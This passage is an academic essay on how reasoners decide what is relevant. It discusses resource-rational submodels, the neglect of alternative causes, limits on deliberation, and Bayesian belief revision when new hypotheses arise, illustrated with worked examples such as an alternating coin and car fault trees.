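Icard and Goodman offer their theory partly to explain psychologists' finding that people often mistakenly neglect alternative causes, as you would if you forgot that Mary might have lost her gloves. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, 2010) compared predictive judgments, in which people estimate how likely an effect is given a cause, with diagnostic judgments, in which they estimate how likely a cause is given an effect.

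Their first experiment tested 265 mental health practitioners attending a course on psychiatric drugs. One group predicted a symptom from a disorder, for example how likely a woman with depression was to be lethargic. The other group reasoned from the symptom to the disorder. The next day, both groups answered again, with the question now stating that no other cause of the symptom was present. Because only depression could then cause the lethargy, the first group's estimates should fall and the second group's should rise. Two further experiments asked students similar questions about people's goals and about causes that pass something on, as when a mother's drug addiction affects her baby, but with different students answering the two versions.

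| Participants and rating scale | Prediction, other causes possible | Prediction, no other causes | Diagnosis, other causes possible | Diagnosis, no other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 265 practitioners (1 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 75 students, goals (0 to 100) | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
| 63 students, transmission (0 to 100) | 74.7 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 93.9 |

The diagnoses rose each time, as they should, but the predictions hardly changed. People seem to have considered the other causes when diagnosing and ignored them when predicting.

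Icard and Goodman's explanation is that ignoring other causes distorts diagnosis more than prediction. Suppose that half of a doctor's patients have depression, that depression produces lethargy with probability 0.6, and that other causes produce it with probability 0.5. The probability that a depressed patient is lethargic is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but a doctor who forgets the other causes says 0.6. The probability that a lethargic patient is depressed is about 0.62, but she says 1 because she considers no other cause of lethargy. The divergence between the correct probabilities and hers is 0.13 bits for the prediction and infinite for the diagnosis.

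The divergence becomes finite if effects sometimes happen spontaneously. The average divergence for diagnosis is 0.916 bits if the chance of this is 5 percent, and 1.740 bits if it is 1 percent. The average for prediction is only 0.357 bits, so a reasoner who has to use a smaller model should use it for prediction.

That gets the direction right, but the amounts are a problem. If the penalty for an extra variable is 0.02 bits, as in the weather example, the other causes are worth including in both kinds of judgment. On these averages, the penalty would have to exceed about 0.36 bits, 18 times as much, before people should include them for diagnosis but not for prediction. It might be that large, since recalling a possible cause of lethargy may be harder than recalling yesterday's weather. But nobody has measured the penalty independently, and if it can be set to any value, the theory can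 fit a wide range of behaviour.

The expected-utility figures are a more direct difficulty. The agent that acts on one random sample loses about four and a half times as much by neglecting alternatives in prediction as in diagnosis (0.198 against 0.044 on the scale Icard and Goodman use for these figures). It should therefore neglect them in diagnosis rather than in prediction, which is the opposite of what people do. In the lethargy example, forgetting the other causes reduces the agent's chance of a correct prediction from 0.68 to 0.56. It raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 0.53 to 0.62, because the agent then always chooses the likelier answer.

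For an agent that calculates the probabilities exactly, the order is reversed, with an average loss of 0.378 in diagnosis and 0.174 in prediction. Icard and Goodman conclude that, if their theory is right, people must be taking many samples or calculating in some other fairly accurate way. That is plausible with only three variables. If so, the one-sample agent, which gave the strongest case for ignoring Mary's lost gloves, is not a good model of the people in these experiments.

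### A trade-off or a habit?

If people weigh accuracy against effort each time, they should stop neglecting other causes when the error is large. Fernbach and Rehder (2013), in *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, tested this by teaching 96 students about invented categories, such as a type of star called a Myastar. The students might learn that high density causes a Myastar to have many planets with a probability of 40 percent, and that other causes produce many planets in either 25 or 75 percent of the stars without high density. They could look at a diagram of the causes, so they didn't have to remember anything.

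A dense star should have many planets with probability 0.55 if the other causes are weak, and 0.85 if they are strong. The students gave the same ratings in both cases. Other students also ignored the other causes when they learned that density had a strength of 80 percent, which reduces the difference to 10 points. Both groups had understood the information, because they used it correctly when they heard that a star did *not* have high density. Fernbach and Rehder concluded that people neglect alternative causes out of a general habit, regardless of how much accuracy they lose.

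The habit can even lead people to treat evidence for a claim as evidence against it. In an earlier experiment, some participants learned that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate before the 2010 US elections. They were less willing to bet on the Republicans winning the House of Representatives than participants who had learned nothing. The endorsement was weak evidence for a Republican win, but it seems to have made people forget the stronger reasons to expect one.

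Icard and Goodman acknowledge results of this kind. They suggest that people may choose how much detail to include by a general rule rather than case by case, for example by including alternative causes in diagnosis and omitting them in prediction. Such a rule would be right on average but badly wrong in particular cases.

Some psychologists doubt that people neglect alternative causes when predicting. Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos cite experiments by Denise Cummins suggesting that people take the predictive question to mean "how likely is the effect if this is the only cause present?" If so, they are right to ignore other causes. When Cummins worded the question more precisely, the answers came closer to the correct ones. Björn Meder and colleagues also found that people considered alternative causes when predicting.

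*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) reports more recent evidence, from an experiment in which 70 people chose how finely to observe a causal system while learning to control it. They gradually moved to a medium level that was just detailed enough for the task, whereas people who wanted only to save effort would have kept to the coarsest level. This is what resource rationality predicts, and it is better evidence than the neglect of alternatives because people adjusted to the task as they went along. It is less clear whether adjusting helped them, because the link between a person's choices on a task and their success on it was positive but unreliable. The experiment also gave them a ready-made set of levels to choose from, which people don't have in ordinary life.

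### Retrieving the model piece by piece

Icard and Goodman say which submodel is best but not how a reasoner could find it. Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos propose a procedure that starts from the question and works backwards through its causes. At each stage it calculates the highest and lowest values the answer could have, given what it has retrieved so far. The reasoner can stop as soon as this range is narrow enough for her purpose.

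In the weather example, suppose it has been sunny every day for as long as anyone can remember, and someone wants to know whether the pressure will be high tomorrow.

1. She retrieves the direct cause of tomorrow's pressure, which is today's pressure. If that is high, the answer is 0.9, and if it is low, the answer is 0.1. She doesn't know which it is, but the true answer has to lie between the two.
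2. She goes back to yesterday's pressure and takes account of today's sunshine. The answer is now 0.88 if yesterday's pressure was high and 0.35 if it was low.
3. She goes back another day and takes account of yesterday's sunshine as well. The range shrinks to between 0.64 and 0.87.

After three steps she knows that high pressure is more likely than not, whatever happened before. She hasn't had to consider the rest of the past or judge it irrelevant.

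The mathematics behind this is simple. Write E for the evidence and S for the unobserved variables at the edge of what she has retrieved. The answer is an average over the possible values s of S:

P(answer | E) = Σ P(answer | s, E) × P(s | E)

An average can't be higher than the highest value or lower than the lowest. She might need the whole network to find the weights P(s | E), but she can find the highest and lowest values without the weights.

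For this to work, everything beyond the edge must affect the answer only through the edge. This is obviously true in a chain, but a reasoner who has retrieved only part of a tangled network usually can't tell whether it is. Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos therefore attach a time to each variable. Causes come before their effects, so if the reasoner has traced every path back past a certain time, the variables at the edge screen off everything earlier. They cite evidence that people have expectations about how long a cause takes to produce its effect.

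This is an advance on the robots that had to finish sorting their knowledge before they could act. The question and the arrows determine the boundary, and the reasoner has a guarantee about what lies outside it. The number of steps also depends on how hard the case is. If today had been cloudy after the long run of sunshine, she would have needed five steps to be sure that high pressure was still more likely.

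To keep this guarantee, however, the procedure must retrieve all the direct causes of a variable at each step, including the minor ones that Icard and Goodman's submodels leave out. It would bring up Mary's lost gloves as soon as it looked for the causes of her wearing cycling gloves. If there are thirty yes-or-no variables at the edge, their values can combine in more than a billion ways, and finding the highest and lowest answers may be as hard as the original calculation. The procedure works best when a few variables at each stage carry all the influence of the past, as in the weather chain.

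### The comparison with the full model

The most obvious objection to Icard and Goodman's theory is that it seems circular. To find that ignoring Mary's lost gloves loses 0.594 bits, we had to calculate the probability of 0.673 in the full model. Anyone who has done that calculation has the best answer and no longer needs a smaller model. Icard and Goodman concede that their analysis takes a "god's eye" point of view.

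Whether this is a fault depends on what the theory is for. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard says the theory of rationality has two roles here, as a standard for assessing decisions and as a source of hypotheses about how the mind works. A standard can be useful even if the person it applies to can't calculate it. We can say that a chess player chose well in the time she had, even though she could not have compared all the ways of choosing. But the relevance problem is about how people find what they need, and explaining that requires a mechanism.

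Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, say where the mechanism might come from. They define the best heuristic, or mental shortcut, for a situation as the one that maximises

expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

and they argue that people never have to solve this problem directly. Evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved it for them. A person facing a decision can then apply a simple rule without having to discover it on the spot.

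An agent can learn which smaller model to use without access to the full model. A mechanic who checks only the battery and the fuel when a car won't start can see how often this gets the car going and how long it takes. If a different set of checks works better on old cars in winter, she can learn that by trying both and comparing the results, without calculating how far either set is from a complete model of the car. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a 2017 model by Lieder and Griffiths in which an agent learns from experience to predict which way of thinking suits each type of problem.

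I think this answers the charge of circularity for recurring problems. A learned habit also fits Fernbach and Rehder's results better than a fresh calculation would, because a habit tends to persist even when it leads to large errors.

New problems are harder. The mechanic's experience helps only if she recognises the type of problem, and any two problems are alike in some ways and different in others. If she classifies cars by colour, she will learn nothing useful. Lieder and Griffiths accept that having a separate heuristic for every situation would take far too many mental resources, partly because it is difficult to choose between them. They suggest that even a resource-rational mind may need heuristics for choosing heuristics, and say more research is needed to show how closely people approach the ideal.

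### Deciding how much to deliberate

Using heuristics to choose heuristics leads back to Fodor's regress of rules for choosing rules. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives a version of this regress. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement should first decide how to think about it, since thinking takes effort. But deciding how to think also takes effort, so the same reasoning requires another decision before that one, and so on. If she has to take every such step, she will never save anything.

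Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who studied the limits of human reasoning, gave one traditional reply, that behaviour is rational in the relevant sense if it results from appropriate deliberation. Some theorists have extended this upwards, trying to show that the series of decisions settles at some level, which then determines what is rational at all the levels below. Thorstad objects that this makes too many mistakes rational. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but many intelligent people say 10 cents. It may be sensible not to double-check every easy-looking sum, but that doesn't make "10 cents" a rational answer.

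Another reply is to stop as soon as the result is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Thorstad can't see how this helps, because someone has to decide what counts as good enough, and that decision can call for deliberation too. Chow makes a similar complaint about philosophers who appeal to satisficing to explain how we find what is relevant. Saying that a search stops when it meets a standard doesn't explain how the mind sets the standard or recognises that the search has met it.

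Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level independently. An act is rational if it is the best one available, and a way of deliberating is rational if it is the best way to deliberate, given the time and effort it takes. Most people soon run out of levels, because they cannot deliberate about deliberating about deliberation. Even if someone could, doing nothing would probably be best at the twelfth level.

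This gives a sensible result for the driver whose car won't start. Suppose she never considers whether she left the radio on, because in her experience that is hardly ever the reason. Her habit may be a good one even on the day it leads her to the wrong conclusion, so we can criticise the conclusion without saying that she should have thought longer.

This means the regress doesn't show that limited agents can't be rational. It doesn't explain how people stop deliberating, but Thorstad mentions psychological research that might. People seem to monitor their thinking largely through feelings, such as a sense that an answer is right or that something is off, and responding to a feeling doesn't require another round of deliberation. Even when people get a problem like the bat and the ball wrong, they take longer and feel less sure than they do with a similar problem without a trap.

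### Where the full model ends

Fodor and Chow object that the sleeping dog strategy requires somebody to have already decided what is relevant. The same objection applies to any rule for ignoring things. The theories of Icard and Goodman and of Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos partly answer it. Nobody has to say in advance that the weather a month ago is irrelevant to tomorrow's, because this follows from the probabilities. A learner can also gradually work out where to draw the line between what to consider and what to ignore, by trying different places and seeing the results.

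But any such boundary lies inside the full model, which has its own boundary, set by the choice of variables and arrows. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this choice the frame and says that "the frame is not certified by the method." A medical model may predict accurately for patients like those in its original data but fail in a different population, and checking its accuracy on the original patients could not have revealed this.

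The KL divergence also has this limitation, because it measures how far a submodel is from the full model, not from the truth. If Mary wears cycling gloves because she has taken up weightlifting, and nothing in your full model connects gloves with weights, a submodel can have a divergence of zero and still be badly wrong. Likewise, the upper and lower bounds from piecewise retrieval are guaranteed only if the network is correct. Icard and Goodman offer one hint about how people get beyond their current model: they often seem to add a new causal variable when they meet an apparent contradiction. If Mary turns up in cycling gloves day after day without a bicycle, you may well start looking for another explanation, but like the robot foreman whose trucks all left at once, you still have to think of it yourself.

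## When the right hypothesis is not in the space

Bayes' rule multiplies priors, so it can never raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero, or of one that has no prior because nobody has thought of it. If you hadn't considered that Mary might lift weights, conditionalization alone would never lead you to that hypothesis, however long you watched her in her cycling gloves.

Giving probability to a possibility that had a prior of zero is almost the only thing Bayesian updating cannot do. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reports a result by Molavi (2025) about an observer who knows only the distribution of people's posteriors. The observer can reconcile that distribution with Bayesian updating unless the average posterior gives some probability to such a possibility. Any other distribution could come from people who update correctly, though perhaps on a very bad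 model.

### A coin that alternates

Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for 100 tosses. The woman watching it considers only two hypotheses. The tosses are independent under both, but the probability of heads is 0.4 under one and 0.7 under the other. She initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5.

The sequence contains 50 heads and 50 tails, so the likelihoods are:

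0.4^50 × 0.6^50 = 0.24^50 ≈ 1.0 × 10^-31

0.7^50 × 0.3^50 = 0.21^50 ≈ 1.3 × 10^-34

The odds in favour of 0.4 are now about 794 to 1, so she is 99.87 percent sure of it. But neither hypothesis is true. Her model is misspecified, meaning that its hypothesis space does not contain the process that produced the data. Updating then usually settles on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, even if that divergence is large. She gives heads a probability of 0.40 on the next toss, and it lands heads.

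"It alternates" would have given the sequence a probability of 1/2, because the only uncertainty is which side comes first. If she had given this hypothesis a prior of one in a billion billion, it would have overtaken the others within 60 tosses, and after 100 the odds in its favour would have been about ten trillion to one. With a prior of zero, no number of tosses could have raised its probability.

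She would also have said that the order of the tosses was irrelevant, and by probability theory's definition she would have been right. In her model, once she knows that there were 50 heads, learning their order doesn't change the probability of either hypothesis or of the next toss. But if "it alternates" is in the space, the order becomes the most important fact about the data. This is a serious limit on the Bayesian account of relevance. It identifies the facts that matter to the hypotheses a reasoner already has, which may not include the fact that could have led her to a better one.

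Nothing in the calculation would have alarmed her. A likelihood as small as 10^-31 is normal for 100 tosses, because a fair coin gives every sequence of that length a probability of about 8 × 10^-31.

Never having thought of a possibility is different from giving it a probability of zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that someone who gives an event probability zero is certain that it will not happen, and would bet her entire wealth on that. Someone who has never thought of the event has no opinion about it. The standard model hides this difference. Since the woman's two probabilities add up to 1, the model represents her as ready to bet everything that one of the two hypotheses is true, although she has never considered the question.

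### Small worlds

Leonard Savage gave Bayesian decision theory its classic form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), but he knew that nobody can list every possibility. He contrasted the proverbs "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". The first, taken to the extreme, would mean choosing one plan for your whole life that accounts for every state the world might be in. Savage thought this ridiculous, so he proposed applying the theory to "small worlds", which contain only a few of the distinctions one could make.

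In Savage's example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl to make an omelette and has a sixth egg that may be rotten. The small world has two states (the egg is good or rotten) and three acts: break the egg into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The state "the egg is good" covers an enormous number of more detailed possibilities, including some in which a guest is allergic to eggs. The small world is good enough if these details would not change the choice of act.

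Icard and Goodman could measure each smaller model against a full one, but Savage's cook has no full model to use. If she hasn't thought of the guest's allergy, she can't calculate how much she loses by leaving it out. Savage, one of the theory's founders, left this part of the relevance problem outside it. He admitted that he could not state criteria for selecting a small world, and thought that the selection might always be a matter of judgment and experience.

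### None of the above

An obvious repair is to add the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis in 1970. If it has a positive prior, the reasoner is no longer certain that the truth is on her list.

The trouble is that updating also requires a likelihood for the catch-all. Suppose a known hypothesis has a prior of 0.9, the catch-all has the remaining 0.1, and the known hypothesis gives the evidence a probability of 0.01. If the catch-all gives the evidence a probability of 0.001, then

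P(known | E) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1) ≈ 0.99

But if the catch-all gives it a probability of 0.5, then

P(known | E) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.15

So the same evidence makes the known hypothesis almost certain or rather improbable, depending on how probable that evidence is under the catch-all, and nobody knows how to choose that number. An example is the probability of some astronomical observation in 1890, supposing that every theory anyone had thought of was false. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability", and *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) shows that most writers on the subject have agreed with him.

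In the coin example, suppose the woman gives the catch-all a prior of 0.01. If she takes it to mean that all sequences are equally likely, its posterior rises to about 0.13. If she reserves a millionth of the catch-all's probability for "it alternates", the catch-all's likelihood is at least 5 × 10^-7, and the catch-all becomes practically certain. But only someone who had already thought of alternation would know to do this.

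Salmon avoided the problem by comparing only the hypotheses on the list. The catch-all doesn't affect the ratio between two of them, so the odds of 794 to 1 in favour of 0.4 over 0.7 are correct however we treat it. This is sound, but it shows only which of the two is better, not that both are hopeless.

De Canson thinks philosophers have been unfair to the catch-all. She imagines someone who receives a wrapped book and has considered only that it might be a novel or poetry. If he knows that the giver loves experimental literature, he has good reason to think it is something else, even if he can't say what. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may be confident that the present ones will fail too. Some hypotheses on the list can be as obscure as the catch-all. A person with no training in physics may have heard of two candidate theories and understand neither any better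 than "some other theory". De Canson concludes that the catch-all is at worst an ordinary hypothesis about which we sometimes have little evidence.

Her examples show that a reasoner can sometimes give the catch-all a sensible probability, but they are less help in judging how likely a particular piece of evidence would be if the catch-all were true. If the parcel weighs half a kilo, knowing the friend's tastes does little to help the recipient estimate how probable that weight is for a kind of book the recipient has never imagined.

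Where similar cases recur, experience can suggest how probable it is that the next one will be something new. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a rule that statisticians developed for problems such as the discovery of new species. After T observations of k different kinds, the rule is:

P(next one is a new kind) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

Here θ represents how much novelty the observer expects at the start, and α how much each new kind raises that expectation. Suppose a mechanic sets θ at 1 and α at 0.5. If she has seen 99 broken-down cars with 12 different faults among them, the probability that the next car has a fault she has never seen is (6 + 1)/100, or 0.07. If she has seen 40 different faults, it is 0.21. She can calculate this without any idea what the new fault might be. But the rule applies only if the cars are comparable and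 the order in which they arrive does not matter, and in the coin example order did matter.

### The branches that nobody missed

People could in principle use their general knowledge to notice how much a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with our driver's question of why a car won't start. They showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of possible causes, and asked them to estimate what share of failures was due to each main branch. The last branch was "all other problems". Some people saw the full tree, while others saw a version with three main branches removed. The table gives the average estimates in percent.

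| Cause | Full tree | Starter, ignition and vandalism removed | Battery, fuel and other engine problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Vandalism | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

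When the researchers removed the starter, the ignition and vandalism from the list, those causes still belonged under "all other problems", so the probability of that category should have risen by 39 points, but it rose by 6. In the other shortened version, it should have risen by 53 points but rose by 15. People gave most of the missing probability to the causes still listed. Experienced car mechanics, who certainly knew about the omitted causes, were also insensitive to their removal.

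The participants had a catch-all category in front of them, and they would have recognised the missing causes. So adding "all other problems" to a list gives little protection if the person using it judges the probability of that category by what comes to mind. In this experiment, people failed to recall relevant knowledge they already had, like the driver who forgets the radio. They are unlikely to be any better at allowing for causes they have never heard of.

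### Making room for a new hypothesis

Suppose the driver finally hears about corroded terminals, the hypothesis she was missing. How should she change her probabilities? Glymour raised this question about science in 1980, and philosophers call it the problem of new theories. Nineteenth-century physicists had no probability for special relativity because they had never considered it. When Einstein proposed it, they had no old P(H|E) to adopt as their new probability.

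In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called reverse Bayesianism. When a reasoner learns of a new possibility, she should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Suppose the driver gives a flat battery 0.6, an empty tank 0.3 and a broken starter 0.1. She then learns about corroded terminals and decides to give them 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old possibilities, so they drop to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. A flat battery is still twice as probable as an empty tank. If she later rules out corroded terminals, ordinary conditionalization restores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the rule can naturally be seen as Bayesian updating in reverse.

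The rule leaves open how much probability to give the new hypothesis. If she gave corroded terminals 0.5 instead of 0.2, the ratios among the old hypotheses would be the same. The rule is attractive because merely hearing of another possible fault seems to be no reason to change how likely one thinks the battery is compared with the tank. This is exactly right for the coin. Adding the hypothesis "it alternates" does not affect the comparison between 0.4 and 0.7, because those two hypotheses exclude each other and each gives the data a definite likelihood.

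With ordinary beliefs, becoming aware of a new possibility can change the ratio between the probabilities of old ones. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. This makes "warm friends" more probable relative to "affair", because planning a party is something warm friends do. It would be odd to call him irrational for this change.

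Awareness growth can also split old possibilities instead of adding to them. In another of their examples, you are wondering whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. You speak both languages badly, and it occurs to you that the dialogue might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy dialogue, and you associate easy dialogue with thrillers. So you become more confident that the film is a thriller, which changes the ratio between your probabilities for the two genres even though you haven't thought of a new genre.

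A defender of the rule could divide each change into two steps. You first become aware of the new possibility and keep the old ratios, and then you learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing at the second step could count as learning, so the division only serves to protect the rule. Someone could also object that you should have expected a thriller all along, given what you thought of the owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you couldn't have drawn that conclusion until it occurred to you that the dialogue might be easy or difficult, which is what connects the owner to the genre.

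### The tenant and the coin

*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani 2021) gives two examples that are harder to deal with. You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who lives there too. You hear someone singing in the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 to it being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also assign 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

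"Bob" and "a tenant" had the same probability, so if their ratio has to stay the same, the other tenant must get a probability of zero, and you can never take the new possibility seriously. The obvious correction is to apply the rule only to the most specific possibilities, the landlord and Bob. If you give the other tenant 0.2, the landlord and Bob get 0.4 each. The probability that the singer is a tenant rises to 0.6, which is reasonable now that there may be two tenants.

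In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. You then discover that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If you apply the corrected rule and give Stonehenge 0.2, heads and the lion get 0.4 each, and the probability of tails rises to 0.6. But discovering a new picture doesn't make a fair coin more likely to land tails. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the 0.2 for Stonehenge should come out of the lion's 0.5, leaving the lion with 0.3.

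In the two examples, your probabilities before the discovery have the same pattern, and the new possibility has the same logical relations to the old ones. The sensible responses still differ, so no rule that uses only the old probabilities and these relations can be right in both. To respond sensibly, you also need to know something about coins and tenants.

Mahtani suggests that people already have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. If you learned that your friends had another tenant living with them, you would be mildly surprised if you were visiting their shared house for the first time, but astonished if they lived in a small flat where you had stayed many times. You had not thought of the possibility in either case, so the difference must come from something already in your mind. If that was a hidden probability, ordinary conditionalization may be able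 to explain the change after all.

This is plausible for tenants, but it replaces one problem with another. If you had a probability for the other tenant all along, you were like the driver who knew she had left the radio on but didn't think of it. We then need to explain how such knowledge comes to mind. Mahtani also sets aside radically new concepts, which include many of the cases that make the problem of new theories interesting. For example, it is hard to believe that physicists in 1850 had a hidden probability for special relativity.

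### Weaker rules

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by separating two tasks. A person first revises her picture of the possibilities, deciding which new ones correspond to which old ones, and then extends her probabilities to the new picture. In the ten-pence coin example, she has to decide whether what she used to think of as "the lion" is now "tails" or only one kind of tails. A version of reverse Bayesianism that takes this matching as given can handle both of Mahtani's examples. But Roussos leaves open how people match the old possibilities to the new, recommending only that they disturb as little of their earlier reasoning as they can. Much of the judgment about coins and tenants therefore takes place before his version of the rule applies.

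Other authors weaken the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, allow a discovery to eliminate possibilities that previously had positive probability. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, covers discoveries that come with evidence. For example, a patient thinks he has disease A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4 or C with probability 1/4. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, which he didn't know, and that the tests rule out one of them. Under Piermont's rule, he first divides C's probability between the variants and then conditionalizes. If he divides it equally, he ends up with 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. C becomes less probable, but the ratio between A and B stays the same because the news is only about C.

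How much less depends on how he divides the 1/4, which the rule does not determine. He could end up with anything from nearly zero to nearly 1/4 for C. If a discovery rules out part of every old possibility but not the whole of any, the only remaining constraint is that whatever had probability zero must still have probability zero. Piermont regards this as a good feature, because evidence of that kind amounts to a change of paradigm. It is disappointing for anyone who hoped that Bayesian principles would guide them through such a change.

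Even slight doubt about a prior can change the probability ratios a person acts on. In Schipper's 2025 paper, a person is 90 percent confident in a prior that makes two events equally likely, and 10 percent confident in one that makes the first event twice as likely as the second. She acts on whichever prior she trusts most. When she becomes aware of something new, the favoured prior can be extended in ten equally good ways and its rival in only one. Each of the ten extensions gets 9 percent of her confidence and the rival's gets 10 percent, so she switches to the rival. She has followed reverse Bayesianism at every level, but to an observer she seems to have broken it. The numbers are contrived, but the example shows how much can depend on how priors are extended, which the rule leaves open.

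In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew doubts that there is a general rule for such changes. He examines what six arguments for conditionalization imply when people become aware of new possibilities. All six support the same response to new evidence, but they differ here. Some allow any change in probabilities, some impose a modest constraint, and some require people to keep their old probabilities even where this seems much too strict.

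He also gives his own counterexample. You know nothing about the politics of your friend Jan, so you assign a probability of 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have done if you had known about them from the start. This raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2.

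This example is less convincing than Mahtani's. Fischhoff and his colleagues found that people gave a cause of car trouble more weight when the fault tree showed it as two branches instead of one. That looks like a mistake, because drawing a cause in more detail doesn't make it more common. Pettigrew can reply that people know something about cars, whereas you know nothing about Jan, and that no classification of political views is the natural one. But then the 1/3 was little more than a by-product of the list you happened to start with.

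That is close to Pettigrew's diagnosis. He thinks that a prior has authority over you only as long as you continue to see the world through it, and that a new possibility can make you step back and see the prior as the product of an incomplete list of possibilities. Usually this unsettles only related opinions. Learning that Jan might be a leftist will upset your opinions about her politics but not about how many white rhinos are left. If he is right, Bayesian principles explain how to proceed once you have a prior you trust, but they don't determine when you should stop trusting it.

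### When to look for something new

All these rules apply only after the reasoner has become aware of a new possibility, but she also needs a way to tell that one is missing. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent who drops her causal beliefs when she observes something they rule out. In its example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. People start to breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. Nothing in the governor's beliefs could explain this, so he has to change them.

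They contrast him with an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, and every sunrise has matched their prediction. Their belief keeps them from skipping the ritual, so no one can test it and they may hold it forever.

The woman watching the coin is in much the same position as the tribe. Her model gives every sequence of tosses a positive probability, so no sequence can contradict it outright. She might follow a rule that Schipper takes from Ortoleva (2012) and drop her prior after any event to which it gave a very low probability. But no sequence of 100 tosses has a probability above 2 × 10^-16 in her model, so with a threshold of one in a million, she would drop the model whatever happened. To use the rule sensibly, she must first decide which feature of the sequence should count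 as surprising.

Statisticians do this when they check a model. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that checking is an essential part of good Bayesian practice, although it is not itself a case of updating. In the coin example, it could go as follows:

1. Draw a probability of heads from the posterior, which will nearly always be 0.4.
2. Simulate 100 tosses with that probability.
3. Count the runs, which are unbroken stretches of heads or of tails.
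4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and compare the results with the real sequence.

The simulated sequences average about 49 runs and rarely have fewer than 38 or more than 59. The real sequence has 100, so something is badly wrong with the model. The woman can discover this without having thought of alternation, because the assumption that the tosses are independent implies roughly how many runs there should be.

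But she does have to think of counting runs. If she counts heads instead, she finds 50 where the model predicts about 40, which is only mildly surprising. She would naturally respond by adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The number of heads would then be exactly what she expected, but she would be no closer to the truth. Counting runs isn't always enough either. A coin that lands heads twice, then tails twice, and so on, produces 50 heads and 50 runs in 100 tosses, so it would pass both tests as a fair coin. She also can't safely run every test she can think of, because if each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a hundred tests will produce one on average even when the model is correct.

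In *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, William Fauriat argues that no one can audit a frame from inside it. Whatever the frame leaves out is not represented at all, so it does not show up as extra uncertainty. Any procedure for checking the frame depends on a limited list of things to check, so it is another frame with the same problem. Fauriat discloses that a language model wrote the paper's prose, and he stands by the argument.

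He is right that no procedure can guarantee that a model is adequate, as the coin that lands in pairs illustrates. But the test for runs shows that failures can be detected. A model has implications for features of the data that its user never considered, and she can find that these implications are false before she has a better model. However, checking can only detect a misfit with data she already has. Fauriat uses the old example of a turkey whose owner feeds it every morning until the day before the holiday. No test of the turkey's records before that day would have revealed a problem, because they fitted its expectations perfectly.

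### Where the new hypothesis comes from

A failed test shows that something is wrong but not what to believe instead. One possible source of new hypotheses is the old model itself. Halpern and colleagues cite a psychological theory by Bramley and others (2017), on which people keep a single causal model in mind and make small changes to it, such as adding an arrow or reversing one. That would have been enough for the coin. The woman's model has no arrows between the tosses. If she adds an arrow from each toss to the next, with an unknown probability of switching sides, and treats every value of that probability as equally likely, the sequence has a probability of

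1/2 × 1/100 = 0.005

This is far better than 10^-31, and alternation is now the case in which the coin always switches. The same change doesn't help with the coin that lands in pairs, because that coin switches sides on about half its tosses, as a fair coin does. She would also have to add an arrow from the toss before last. And if the governor had no variable for snake-breeding, adding arrows between his existing variables would never have led him to the idea.

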